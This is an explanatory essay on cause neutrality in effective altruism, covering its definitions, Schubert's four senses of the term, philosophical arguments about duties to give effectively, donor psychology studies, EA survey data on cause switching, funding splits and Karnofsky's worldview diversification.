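# Cause neutrality in effective altruism

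## What cause neutrality means, and what it is confused with

Cause neutrality is the norm of choosing which problems to work on by how much good the work can be expected to do, rather than by prior attachment to any of them. It is a central idea in effective altruism (EA), the project of working out how to do the most good with given resources and acting on the findings. A "cause" here is a problem area that can absorb money and work, such as malaria, factory farming or the risk of nuclear war. The usual example, from the EA Forum (the community's discussion site), is a donor who values everyone's welfare equally and learns that other work would help people more than dementia research would. Under this norm, the donor should fund the other work, even if a close relative has dementia. The research may still be worthwhile and the attachment understandable, but the relative's illness doesn't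 make the research more useful to patients.

"Effective altruism" is also the name of the community that pursues the project. Seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) settled on the term in December 2011. CEA now runs conferences, supports local groups and hosts the EA Forum. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introductory essay on the movement's website, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply the ideas. They have paid for malaria nets, campaigned against caging hens and drawn up plans to prevent pandemics, so they constantly face the question of how to choose between causes.

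### The norm and the definition of effective altruism

*Introducing CEA's guiding principles* (2017) defines effective altruism as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had led the drafting of that definition, gave a more exact, two-part version in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). The intellectual part is to find out, using evidence and careful reasoning, how a fixed amount of money or time can do the most good, "tentatively understanding 'the good' in impartial welfarist terms". The practical part is to use the findings to try to improve the world.

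In the phrase "impartial welfarist terms", welfarism is the view that only wellbeing makes one world better than another, and impartiality means that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. MacAskill combines the two in a single condition. If two worlds contain exactly the same individuals, finite in number, and everybody in the first can be paired off with somebody equally well off in the second, the two worlds are equally good. For example, if Ana's wellbeing is 10 and Ben's is 4, swapping their levels leaves the world just as good, because it doesn't matter whose life goes well. If wellbeing stays the same, it also doesn't matter whether one world has more great paintings or more species of beetle. The condition leaves open how to combine different people's wellbeing, so a utilitarian, who wants the largest total, can accept it, and so can someone who gives priority to the worst off. But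 it rules out the view that compatriots count for more than foreigners.

MacAskill's definition adopts impartial welfarism only tentatively, as a working assumption between two extremes. He points out that if the definition allowed any view of the good, white supremacists could count as effective altruists. But tying it to one precise theory would misdescribe a community that argues about such theories all the time. MacAskill thinks that, as the world now stands, the best ways to promote wellbeing are roughly the best ways to promote the good, whatever else the good may include. In a 2015 survey of EA leaders, impartial welfarism had the weakest support of any part of the definition, with 52.5 per cent wanting to include it and 25 per cent not.

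MacAskill calls cause-neutrality and means-neutrality "core parts" of effective altruism. Cause-neutrality is being open in principle to working on any problem. Means-neutrality is being open to any method, as long as it doesn't violate a side constraint, such as a person's rights. He thinks both follow directly from trying to maximise wellbeing impartially.

MacAskill defines effective altruism as a project, not a set of obligations. CEA considered and rejected a conditional duty, that anyone trying to do good with some resources ought to do the most good with them. One difficult case was a person who has already spent most of their resources altruistically and now wants to give a little to a less effective charity that is dear to them. MacAskill thought any answer about whether this is wrong was too controversial to build into a definition. So a donor who funds dementia research for a relative's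 sake has broken no duty in the definition. The gift falls outside the project, and cause neutrality applies only to what people do within it.

CEA stated the norm almost outright in its five principles of 2017. Under "openness", it promises to look for ways of doing good "without committing ourselves at the outset to any particular cause", to consider any group of beneficiaries, and to change course if good arguments or evidence favour another plan. In 2022 a new introduction on the movement's website listed four values instead, beginning with prioritisation. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours sent them to its newsletter readers as *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022), explaining that EA is a way of thinking rather than any particular way of doing good.

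The website has since changed the list again, to match the one in CEA's *Core EA principles*. The four principles are now scope sensitivity (giving weight to how many lives an action benefits), impartiality, scout mindset (trying to see what is true instead of defending one's own ideas) and recognition of tradeoffs. Openness to any cause is no longer listed separately, so readers have to infer it from the other principles. The closest is impartiality, which *Effective altruism in depth* says rules out extra weight for "people or issues solely because they are similar to us or geographically close". Taken literally, that doesn't cover the dementia donor, whose attachment comes from love of a relative and has little to do with similarity or distance. The change probably wasn't meant to allow such attachments, since the same essay says the movement's focus "could easily change". CEA also still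 had the 2017 text on its own site in December 2025, under the title *What is effective altruism?* But the older wording states cause neutrality more clearly.

### Four ideas under one name

People in the effective altruism community use "cause-neutral" to mean several things. In *Understanding cause-neutrality*, a working paper from CEA's research team, Stefan Schubert (2017) distinguished four of these meanings.

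The most common meaning is cause-impartiality, or selecting causes "based on impartial estimates of impact". This is ambiguous between impartiality about means and impartiality about people. Means-impartiality is choosing without favour among the means to one's moral ends, whatever those ends are. Moral impartiality is counting the interests of all who matter morally without favour. Suppose the donor in the dementia example thinks that the welfare of people with dementia matters more than other people's. Dementia research might then be the best choice, as the EA Forum entry also says, and the donor could choose it with perfect means-impartiality but would lack moral impartiality. Schubert allowed both readings but suspected that most people mean the two together. The term has to include both to identify anything distinctive about effective altruism, because anyone with goals can be means-impartial,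 including MacAskill's white supremacist.

Holding impartial views isn't enough to make someone cause-impartial either. Schubert gives the example of someone whose ethics favour the global poor but who keeps giving to a local charity out of habit. Methods of measuring results can also bias the choice if they suit some causes better than others. Since nobody can eliminate all such biases, Schubert treats full impartiality as an ideal, and speaks of "attempted" impartiality when people use methods designed to make the comparison fair.

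The ITN framework is the best known of these methods. It compares causes by importance (the scale of the problem), tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness (how little others are doing about it). *Effective altruism in depth* uses this kind of comparison to argue for pandemic prevention. Terrorism has killed around 500,000 people in 50 years, while COVID-19 alone killed over 21 million. Yet the United States has been spending about $280 billion a year on counterterrorism and about $8 billion on preventing pandemics. These figures bear on importance and neglectedness but not on tractability, because they don't show whether another billion would prevent a pandemic. The criteria also often conflict. The Centre for Effective Altruism notes that important problems tend to be crowded, and neglected ones hard to make progress on. This leaves a lot of room for judgement,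 and Schubert warns that people can apply the framework in a way that favours the cause they already liked.

Cause-agnosticism is uncertainty about which cause has the most impact. The uncertainty has to concern the top of the ranking, so someone who is sure of the best three causes but unsure about the rest is not agnostic in any interesting sense. A cause-impartial person should arguably be agnostic before comparing causes, but may reach a firm view afterwards.

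Cause-divergence means investing in several causes at once. Schubert's example is the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), a large foundation that makes grants in many fields. Animal Charity Evaluators, which concentrates on animals, is cause-convergent, and so is the feminist movement.

Cause-generality is investing in capacity that can serve any cause. Some of this capacity is flexible, like money or staff with general skills, and can be moved from one cause to another. Some of it, like better reasoning or a good reputation, helps many causes at once. CEA is a prime example of a cause-general organisation, whereas AI safety research is cause-specific.

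The four ideas are easily confused because they all involve treating causes as equals in some sense, but a donor can be cause-impartial without fitting the other three. Suppose a donor compares a long list of causes fairly, concludes with confidence that fighting malaria does far more good than the rest, and spends everything on bednets. This donor is cause-impartial but not agnostic, backs only one cause, and has built no capacity that another cause could use. If a few causes do vastly more good than the others, as many effective altruists believe, we should expect an impartial donor to concentrate their giving like this. Someone unsure which cause is best does have a reason to try several and learn from the results, or to keep their money flexible, but this reason applies only while they remain unsure.

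A year before Schubert's paper, an exchange on the EA Forum showed that people understood the term differently. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities, recommended only charities that fight poverty. Michelle Hutchinson (2016) argued in *Giving What We Can is Cause Neutral* that the organisation was still neutral. She wrote that a person is cause neutral "if they choose who to help by how much ...". As an example of a choice that isn't neutral, she imagined donating to a campaign for gay marriage in the Church of England because her family had all married in one parish church and her sister couldn't. Hutchinson distinguished neutrality from the breadth of a person's moral concern, so two neutral people may disagree about whether animals matter.

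A commenter named David was puzzled that Hutchinson's definition counted as cause neutral the many organisations that work only on global health, or only on animals, but chose their field by asking where they could help most. He didn't use the term that way. Hutchinson replied that cause neutrality depends on whether a person or organisation would switch if persuaded that another cause was more effective. Otherwise, she said, only people who work on comparing causes would qualify. She added that neutral people can staff an organisation that isn't neutral, if they would leave or close it rather than redirect it to another cause when they changed their minds.

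David then pointed out an inconsistency in Hutchinson's follow-up post. It began by asking why Giving What We Can recommended only poverty charities, given that it was cause neutral, but on her own definition the two were compatible. Hutchinson admitted that it is hard to avoid switching between meanings. In Schubert's vocabulary, she had defined cause-impartiality, David had been thinking of cause-divergence, and her question made sense only if she was half thinking of cause-divergence too. The pledge also involves cause-generality, since it commits members to supporting the most effective organisations in any field.

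The confusion continued after Schubert's paper. A writer on the EA Forum, in *Is a cause balanced EAF front page possible*, first used "cause neutrality" to mean giving all causes equal space on the site, then changed it to "cause balanced" after a reader objected. Anna Salamon (2016) reported an earlier case in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. When the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, made AI safety its focus, some people who shared that priority still wanted it to stay "cause-neutral" so as not to put off other participants. A commenter on Schubert's paper pointed out that this use contradicts his. In this use, the term meant declining to favour a cause even where an impartial estimate favoured it.

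### One cause or several

An example with invented numbers shows why cause neutrality doesn't determine how many causes to support. Cause A yields 12 units of good for the first $1 million, 11 for the second, 10 for the third, and so on, because donors fund the best opportunities first. Cause B yields 8 units for every million, however much it receives.

A neutral donor with $3 million gives it all to A, which produces 33 units, compared with 24 from B. A neutral donor with $10 million gives the first $4 million to A, which produces 42 units. The fifth million would produce 8 units in either cause, so it can go to either. The remaining $5 million goes to B, because a sixth million in A would produce only 7 units. The total is 90 units, compared with 75 if everything went to A and 80 if everything went to B. Both donors put each million where it does the most good, and the second is cause-divergent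 only because the budget is larger.

An even split is among the best choices for the larger donor only because of the numbers in this example. If B yielded 10 units per million, the donor should give $2 million to A and $7 million to B, and the remaining $1 million could go to either. Other people's giving also matters. If somebody else has already given $5 million to A, its average yield is 10 units per million, which is still better than B's 8. But a neutral new donor should give to B, because the next million given to A would yield 7. The Centre for Effective Altruism calls this thinking on the margin. It is also why the ITN framework includes neglectedness, because where others have already done a lot, the best opportunities have often been taken.

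### Neutral before the comparison

Toby Tremlett made a related complaint in *Cause neutrality doesn't mean all EA causes matter equally*, a February 2025 post for the EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty Week*, when users publish unfinished work. Tremlett argues that neutrality is an attitude people bring to comparing causes, not a description of the result. A cause-neutral person starts with no favourites and moves towards a cause only because of something they learn about morality or the facts, rather than starting out devoted to a cause and looking for ways to justify it. Organisations may have good reasons to promote several causes, such as uncertainty or risk aversion, but Tremlett thinks they can't cite cause neutrality as one of them. Tremlett was unsure whether any organisation actually does this, and had no example when a reader asked for one.

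Tremlett also compares neutrality to having a "uniform prior" about which cause to work on, which means giving every option the same probability before looking at the evidence. An old problem with uniform priors is that these probabilities depend on how one draws up the list of options.

If the causes are global health, animal welfare and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential), a uniform prior gives each a one-in-three chance of being the best. But as Schubert remarks, one could just as well count each existential risk as a separate cause. Splitting existential risk into pandemics, nuclear war, AI and asteroids makes six causes, each with a one-in-six chance. The four risks together then have a two-in-three chance, up from one in three, even though nobody has learned anything new about any of the causes. Someone could therefore favour a cause just by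 dividing it finely, and still claim a uniform prior.

The uniform prior is therefore a metaphor for having no favourites, not a usable procedure. Tremlett's other formulation, that only discoveries about morality or the facts should move a person towards a cause, avoids this problem. It even allows a neutral donor to suspect from the outset that a problem with billions of dollars behind it offers fewer good opportunities than one with almost none, because that suspicion concerns impact. Cause-divergence, however, does depend on the list of causes. If A and B in the example above are both branches of global health, the donor with $10 million has supported one cause, but if they are separate causes, the same donations have supported two.

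## Arguments for and against choosing causes by impact

The case for starting without favourites is short. MacAskill's derivation of cause neutrality from the definition of effective altruism comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The aim is to do as much good as possible with whatever money and time people devote to it.
2. The good is wellbeing, and everyone's wellbeing counts equally.
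3. So if working on one cause rather than another would produce more wellbeing, without violating a side constraint, anyone committed to the aim will choose that cause.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any disagreement must be about the premises or about estimates of what each cause would produce. The second premise also leaves room for cause-neutral people to disagree. Suppose $1 million could produce 10 units of wellbeing for comfortable people or 8 units for destitute people. A utilitarian would choose the 10 units, while someone who gives priority to the worst off might choose the 8.

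How much the choice of cause matters depends on how much causes differ in impact. In a commonly cited comparison, $40,000 can either train one guide dog for a blind American or pay for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye disease, in 2,000 people in Africa. Both options help blind people, so most lists of causes put them under the same one. The example is therefore better evidence for choosing charities carefully than for choosing causes neutrally. To compare causes, donors usually have to weigh different kinds of benefits, and the estimates are much less certain.

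Schubert adds two practical arguments. First, people who choose their means impartially can switch causes when they learn that another would do more for their ends, whatever those ends are, while people devoted to one cause may stay with it. Second, a neutral movement that solves its first problem can turn to another, while a movement devoted to that problem may dissolve. Effective altruism is unlikely to need this second advantage soon, since malaria and factory farming are far from over. Schubert also concedes that removing bias takes effort, and that beyond some point the effort may not be worthwhile.

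### Does a donor have a duty to be neutral?

MacAskill's definition contains no duties, so a donor can accept the derivation and still keep the money or give it to a favourite charity. The philosopher Theron Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), argued against the common view that if it's up to you whether to give, it's also up to you where.

Pummer's main example involves two runaway trains, one heading for a single stranger and the other for a hundred. You can stop either train, but not both, by putting your arm on the track, and you will lose the arm. The sacrifice is so large that you may do nothing, though you may also save the hundred. But it seems wrong to give up your arm to save the one when the same sacrifice would have saved a hundred. Pummer's general principle is that it is wrong to do something much worse than an available alternative if the alternative requires no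 greater sacrifice from you and all else is equal.

This has the odd result that someone who saves one life acts wrongly, while a bystander who saves nobody does not. Pummer accepts this. Saving the one would be permissible if the only alternative were to do nothing. But when you could save a hundred with no greater sacrifice, saving the one means deliberately refusing to do something much better.

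The example leaves out that people care about some charities more than others. Pummer counts any loss to a donor's wellbeing, projects, personal concerns or relationships as a sacrifice, so giving to the better charity can require a greater one. But a slight preference doesn't remove the duty. If you would lose an arm whether you saved the one or the hundred, and saving the hundred would also give you a mild sore throat, it would still seem wrong to save the one. The duty becomes less plausible as the extra sacrifice grows, and Pummer doesn't specify the point at which it ends.

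Suppose the donor whose relative has dementia has $1,000 to give, and the money would do much more good if spent on malaria nets than on dementia research. On Pummer's view, the attachment may well permit the donor to give part of the money to the research, but it is less likely to justify giving all of it, because donors can split their gifts. And if the donor cares equally about two dementia charities, but one does much more good, it would be wrong to choose the other. So the duty is weaker between causes, where cause neutrality applies, than within a cause, where attachment doesn't favour either option.

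Jeff McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, doubted that ordinary donors have even this duty. McMahan, an advocate of effective altruism, compared two versions of a fire. In the original, by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, a rescuer who has run into a burning building finds a child and a caged bird, and can carry only one out. She has to take the child, even if she loves birds, because she has already taken the risk and saving the child would require little or no further sacrifice. In McMahan's version, the child and the bird are near different entrances, and there is only time to use one. The rescuer has to choose before taking any risk. Since she was free to stay outside, McMahan could not find a reason why she may not go in for the bird. He thought most giving was like this, because donors choose a charity before they give.

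This works better against Kagan's example than against Pummer's. You still have your arm when you decide which train to stop, so McMahan's reasoning would seem to let you sacrifice it to save one person rather than a hundred, which is hard to believe. McMahan finds his own verdict about the bird counterintuitive, and admits that similar reasoning would seem to permit a rescue that involves a sacrifice by the rescuer and harms someone, even when a harmless method would work just as well. He tentatively suggests that an act can be wrong without being impermissible when the person ought to do something else but the act is still better than doing nothing, though he isn't confident that this idea is coherent. If it is, it seems to fit the dementia donor, who ought to have bought nets but did better than someone who kept the money.

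Thomas Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects to the way these arguments move from rescues to charity in general. Philosophers who reject utilitarianism often stress the separateness of persons, the idea that losses to different people don't add up to a larger loss that somebody suffers. Sinclair argues that defences of a duty to give effectively fail to allow for this when people's claims conflict. A more thorough defence might be possible, but it would cover only help that people have a claim to, and it might not always require helping the greater number. The dementia donor would then have to compare patients' claims with those of children at risk of malaria, rather than simply look for the largest total of wellbeing. The children's claims may well be stronger, since their lives are at stake.

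Horton and Pummer (2017) had already made some allowance for such doubts in *Effective altruism for everyone*, which defended a general principle about promoting good and then offered a less controversial one about aid. Pummer later developed the case in a book, *The Rules of Rescue*. But Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, doubted that the case avoids controversial moral theory as intended.

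Brian Berkey's *Effectiveness and Demandingness* (2020) argues that duties of the form "if you give, give effectively" apply in too few cases to support the movement's central claims. Effective altruists would therefore have to defend a duty to give in the first place. McMahan also suggests arguing that morality demands more than most people think, but this would give up the modesty that makes MacAskill's definition easy to accept. Nobody has shown that a donor deeply attached to a cause must be neutral, though Pummer's argument makes it hard to defend giving much less effectively only out of habit or mild preference.

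### Neutral about causes, but not about values

Cause neutrality, as MacAskill defines it, depends on his impartial welfarism, which doesn't value art or nature for its own sake or allow putting compatriots first. Wanting to protect a rainforest for its own sake therefore doesn't count as a reason when causes are compared. MacAskill also thinks the effective altruism community is unlikely to correct an injustice if it could do more good elsewhere.

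MacAskill replies that if effective altruists became convinced that promoting something other than wellbeing might do the most good, they would replace "benefiting others" with "doing good" in their definition. This is a reasonable answer to the defender of the rainforest, but not to the patriot, because MacAskill describes no similar revision for impartiality. He also points out that wellbeing is part of the good on most or all plausible moral views. That gives almost everyone a reason to be interested in the project, but it doesn't show how much of their money they should give to it.

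People can also choose impartially among the means to other ends. Crisp and Pummer (2020) proposed Effective Justice, a counterpart to effective altruism that would aim at justice. Carl Shulman, commenting on Ian David Moss's *All causes are EA causes* (2016), applied the same thinking to art. He thinks that if the end is art in general, over all time, the best means is probably to reduce existential risk, because a surviving civilisation would produce far more art than we have so far, and its best art would be much better. An art lover who rejects this conclusion probably has a narrower end in mind, such as art in their own community now.

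But this defence makes the norm much weaker. Means-impartiality can help an art lover find the best way to support art, but it gives them no reason to buy malaria nets instead. To compare malaria, factory farming and pandemics, people need a common measure of value, and effective altruism uses impartial wellbeing. A donor who rejects that measure can still use effective altruism's methods, but has no reason to accept the resulting choice of cause.

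### Politics and measurement

According to MacAskill, the most common criticism of effective altruism is that it ignores systemic change. He lists Amia Srinivasan and Iason Gabriel among those who have discussed it, and cites Emily Clough for the version in which a desire to quantify results biases effective altruists against work that is hard to assess, such as political reform.

MacAskill answers that cause neutrality allows for systemic change in principle. If political reform would do the most good, it is the best choice by effective altruism's own standard. In practice, effective altruists have promoted freer migration and new voting systems, and persuaded large companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. They may still have missed something better, such as a campaign for an international law against buying natural resources from dictatorships. But MacAskill calls this "an in-house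 dispute", because the critic and the effective altruist both want to promote wellbeing and disagree only about how.

This is a good reply to the claim that effective altruism rules out politics, but it doesn't answer the charge that the movement's methods are biased. If the usual ways of estimating impact undervalue political work, people who sincerely follow them will keep choosing the wrong causes, even if they are open to any cause in principle. Calling the dispute in-house only shows that effective altruists have their own reasons to correct the bias. MacAskill offers another explanation for the neglect of the resource campaign. He says its chance of success is "astronomically low" and any benefits would come decades later, when extreme poverty will probably be less severe. He may be right, but he gives no calculation for the chance of success, and the critics distrust this kind of estimate.

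The spending figures don't settle the matter either. The Open Philanthropy Project's 2017 grants, as MacAskill lists them, total about $281 million. Global health and development received $118 million, while criminal justice reform received $10 million, and a group of smaller areas that included land use, macroeconomic and immigration policy received another $10 million. Political work might receive a small share because donors undervalue it, or because it does less good per dollar. A preference for measurable results alone can't explain the whole pattern, because the foundation also spent $43 million on risks from advanced AI, where no trial could measure the benefits. A more direct test would compare forecasts for political campaigns with what the campaigns achieved.

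### Donors who will not give up their cause

Even if the norm is sound, it may put off most of the people it could influence. Moss, who had spent his career in the arts, called cause neutrality "probably EA's greatest innovation" but thought that insisting on it would keep the movement small. He repeated the argument in a 2017 Stanford Social Innovation Review article, "In Defense of Pet Causes."

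Moss and his wife gave half of their charity budget to groups recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, a quarter to fighting homelessness in Washington, DC, and a quarter to the arts. Both considered the local and artistic commitments non-negotiable, and effective altruism offered no advice on how to meet them well. Moss therefore proposed "domain-specific effective altruism", which would help donors find the most effective options within a cause or place they won't give up. He compared its advocates to a hospital employee whose colleagues will treat only patients they already know. She should first ask them to treat everyone according to need. If they refuse, she can still save lives by persuading them to treat the most urgent of those patients first.

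As evidence, Moss cited a 2010 Hope Consulting study of affluent American donors. Only 4 per cent said effectiveness was the main reason for a gift, and 3 per cent researched it to choose between organisations. These figures do not show whether donors would choose differently if someone gave them information about effectiveness.

Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) investigated this in five studies in *Impediments to Effective Altruism*. They first asked 126 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far various choices should depend on personal taste rather than objective measures. Choosing a charity scored 4.85, close to choosing a restaurant (4.74) and well above choosing an investment (3.74) or a medical treatment (3.42). Only art scored higher, at 5.68.

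The second study, with 404 participants recruited online, was about a donor named Mary. For $100, she could feed five children in Africa for a month or give one homeless person in her community two hours of job training. Some participants read that Mary felt connected to distant causes, and others that she felt connected to local ones. The researchers asked where Mary should give, and which charity she should choose if she wanted to do the greatest good for the greatest number. Answers ran from 1 (definitely the local charity) to 7 (definitely the African one), and the main analysis used only each person's first answer.

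When Mary felt connected to distant causes, participants gave nearly the same average answers about where she should give (5.26) and which charity would do the most good (5.59). When she felt connected to her community, participants leaned towards the local charity as the place to give (3.00), but still leaned slightly towards the African one as doing more good (4.55). Mary's feelings also seem to have affected judgements of impact, since the score for the most good was about a point lower in this case although the charities were the same. Attachment may therefore bias people's estimates of impact as well as lead them to set those estimates aside.

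In the third study, 401 people imagined donating $250 to a charity or investing it in a stock, using a website with accurate ratings. They could sort the options by rating or by category. Those donating were more likely than those investing to put their preferred category ahead of the ratings. In the last two studies, people were less willing to accept an ineffective choice when the person deciding was in a position of responsibility. Cause neutrality may therefore be easier to promote among professional grantmakers than among people giving away their own money.

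The second and third studies used imagined gifts, so they are better evidence of what people think donors should do than of what donors actually do. In *Many obstacles to effective giving*, Lucius Caviola and co-authors suggested a further test of the explanation. If preferences cause ineffective giving, telling people how to give effectively should make no difference. Nobody appears to have directly replicated the experiments by Berman and colleagues. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025) reports a replication with 1,403 American participants, but it covers older studies by Baron and Szymanska on biases in charitable giving.

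The experiments give Moss some support. Berman and colleagues note that in earlier research, people were much more likely to choose the most effective option when they could compare options within one cause, such as saving one child or eight from the same disease. So it is probably easier to persuade donors to give more effectively within their cause than to switch causes.

Whether effective altruists should spend their time persuading donors to give better within their chosen cause is a separate question. One commenter on Moss's post, apparently Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, offered an illustration in which a typical American charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, a good one does 10 and the best international charities do 300. Moving a donor from the typical charity to the good American one then gains 9 units per dollar, while moving them to the best international ones gains 299. Advocates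 would have to persuade about 33 donors to improve within their cause to match the gain from one who switches.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 300 units of good per dollar. If the best international charities did only 50 units, the gain from switching would be 49, and five or six donors could match it. Shulman found another commenter's claims of much larger gaps implausible. Moss added that some people have unusual influence within their field. His own arts publication had about 10,000 followers, so he could easily reach dozens of arts donors, and Todd agreed that this kind of advantage could outweigh the difference. In such cases, someone who estimates impact impartially could conclude that they should help donors who will never be cause-neutral.

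## Whether the community follows the norm

The causes that effective altruists support do not show whether they chose neutrally. A donor can compare causes fairly and still give everything to bednets, while someone who splits their money evenly between causes may do it out of habit. It is more useful to ask whether people change causes when they hear better arguments, whether anyone compares causes before dividing up the money, and what reasons people give for exceptions.

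### Changing causes

Most of what we know about members' opinions comes from the EA Survey, which researchers repeat every year or two. Anyone can answer it, so MacAskill treats its figures as suggestive rather than definitive.

According to Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42 per cent of the 1,944 people who answered the question had changed cause since joining the movement. Of those who named their original cause, 57 per cent said global poverty and 11 per cent climate change. The researchers inferred their new causes from another question, in which respondents had to pick one of five broad causes. About 54 per cent of those who had changed picked the long-term future and catastrophic risks, compared with 41 per cent of the whole sample.

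A switching rate of 42 per cent is high. We probably wouldn't expect that many of a cancer charity's supporters to have moved to another disease, though there is no comparison group to check this against. But the movement was mostly in one direction. Of the people who picked global poverty, 84 per cent had never changed cause, while 55 per cent of those who picked the long-term future had changed. Global poverty was the usual starting point, so most switches were bound to be away from it, but few people seem to have switched to it. This could be because the arguments for the long-term future are good, or because people adopt the opinions of a group they have joined.

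In *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (2024), Jamie Elsey and David Moss (not the Ian David Moss who defended pet causes) reported on a supplementary survey of about 600 people. Researchers asked whether respondents would still have got involved if the community had not been significantly engaged with the causes that most interested them at the time. Of those surveyed, 57.2 per cent thought it at least probable that they would have, and 31.5 per cent thought it more likely that they wouldn't.

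Some of the 31.5 per cent may still accept cause neutrality. The question was about joining, which many people do before they have heard the arguments for other causes. Someone who had already compared causes and settled on malaria would also have had little reason to join a community that ignored it. The majority's answer is weak evidence too, because they were guessing about something that didn't happen, and people like to think that they joined for the ideas.

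### Why engaged members favour longtermist causes

In the 2024 round, about 1,850 people rated how much priority each cause should have. AI risk and global health tied for first, and about 70 per cent of respondents called each a top or near-top priority. Respondents also said how they would divide the community's resources between broad groups of causes. Those who considered themselves highly engaged gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes, which people support mainly for their effect on the long-run future, and 29.6 per cent to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7 per cent to longtermist causes and 45.8 per cent to near-term ones.

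Highly engaged people may have learned more about the arguments and found them convincing. They may also have conformed to friends and possible employers who favour these causes. Or perhaps nobody changed their mind, and people who care most about global health are less likely to get deeply involved in a community that offers them less.

A small selection effect can produce such a gap. Suppose 350 of 1,000 newcomers favour longtermist causes and nobody ever changes their mind. If 61 per cent of the longtermists and 52 per cent of the others become highly engaged, longtermists will make up 39 per cent of the highly engaged and 30 per cent of the rest.

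Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because highly engaged respondents in 2019 were also more likely to have switched causes. But both learning and conformity lead people to switch, and a one-time, opt-in survey can't separate the two. To do that, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, including those who left the community, and record what they read and whom they met.

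The link between engagement and support for longtermist causes may partly reflect how engagement is measured. Grayden, a commenter on Elsey and Moss's post, argued that the measure depends largely on doing direct work in the community, so people who care about global health count as less engaged even if they are just as committed. The survey team replied that the pattern also appears with other measures. Even people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge leaned more towards longtermist causes, although the organisation used to recommend only poverty charities. Another commenter, Devon, said it was unsurprising that longtermist work has many supporters, since most of the money for building the community goes to it. The team guessed that the endorsement of leading figures mattered a lot, partly independently of the money.

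People's priorities at least fit their other beliefs. In the 2022 survey, 46 per cent agreed that the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed tended to rate AI risk higher and global poverty lower, and those who thought ants may well feel pain tended to rate animal welfare higher. We would expect this from neutral people who disagree about morality and the facts, but also from people who chose a cause first and picked up its arguments later. Younger people and men also leaned more towards longtermist causes. Neither age nor gender is a reason to think a cause does more good, though both might affect which arguments a person finds convincing.

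### Where the money goes

Moore (2026), who works at Giving What We Can, roughly estimated where the money went in 2025 for more than 70 organisations that raise or direct money for effective charities. The table compares these estimates with the 2017 grants of the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving.

| Cause | Open Philanthropy, 2017 (MacAskill) | Coefficient Giving, 2025 (Moore) | All effective giving, 2025 (Moore) |
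|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | 42% | about 35% | about 50% |
| Catastrophic risks, including AI | 28% | about 50% | about 30% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | about 10% | about 10% |
| Scientific research | 13% | no separate figure | no separate figure |
| Climate change | no separate figure | no separate figure | about 5% |
| Other or unclear | 8% | about 5% | about 5% |

The categories don't match exactly, but the foundation's move towards catastrophic risks is too large for the labels alone to explain. Even if all the scientific research funded in 2017 had been about catastrophic risks, those risks would have received 41 per cent of the money, well short of 50 per cent. Global health's share fell, but it didn't necessarily receive fewer dollars, because a smaller share of a larger budget can be more money.

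The overall split mostly reflects two organisations, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, which account for about 80 per cent of the money. Everything GiveWell directed in 2025 went to global health. Moore estimates that about 40 per cent of the remaining organisations' money went to global health, 20 per cent to catastrophic risks, 20 per cent to climate change and 10 per cent to animals. The community's priorities can therefore look quite different depending on whether we count people or dollars.

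### Worldview diversification

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and used to run it, argued in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that the foundation should support several causes. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, for example that chickens matter morally or that most of our impact lies in the far future. The foundation puts substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible.

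Karnofsky first gives the case against doing this. The foundation estimated that each $1 spent persuading companies to stop using caged hens spared over 200 hens from cages. If each hen gains two years of life that are 25 per cent better, that dollar does as much good as adding about 100 hen-years. Saving one year of human life with malaria nets cost about $100. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a human's should therefore conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a hen's year is worth a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter at all, they do none. The two options are unlikely to do roughly equal good per dollar, so a donor who wants the highest expected value seems to have reason to give everything to the one they think is probably better.

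The main reply is that spending more on one cause brings diminishing returns. Karnofsky's intuition was that in causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and $1 million does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. At that rate, a donor with $10 million does 10 units of good by spending it all under the best worldview, but 14 by spending $1 million under each.

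This donor is cause-neutral, like the one who divided $10 million between causes A and B, but an even split isn't the best choice here. If the same rule about diminishing returns held at every scale, the donor would do best by giving about $5.3 million to the best worldview and about $0.5 million to each of the others, for a total of 15.7 units. If the best worldview were 100 times as good as the others, giving it everything would produce 200 units, compared with 109 from an even split. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. But he thinks the plausible ones are "in the same ballpark", mainly because he distrusts the calculations that make them look far apart. The argument therefore depends on how far we should trust figures like those for the hens.

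Karnofsky's other main argument is about fairness. People with irreconcilable values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would support everyone's causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. If a donor's own cause could still do half as much good with a tenth of the money, each person would have much more to gain from the agreement than to lose. It's less clear that this counts as cause neutrality. The agreement doesn't favour anyone's pet cause, but MacAskill's derivation also requires ranking causes by a single estimate of impact, and the agreement doesn't do that. It seems closer to neutrality between moral views, and the foundation still has to decide which views are plausible enough to include.

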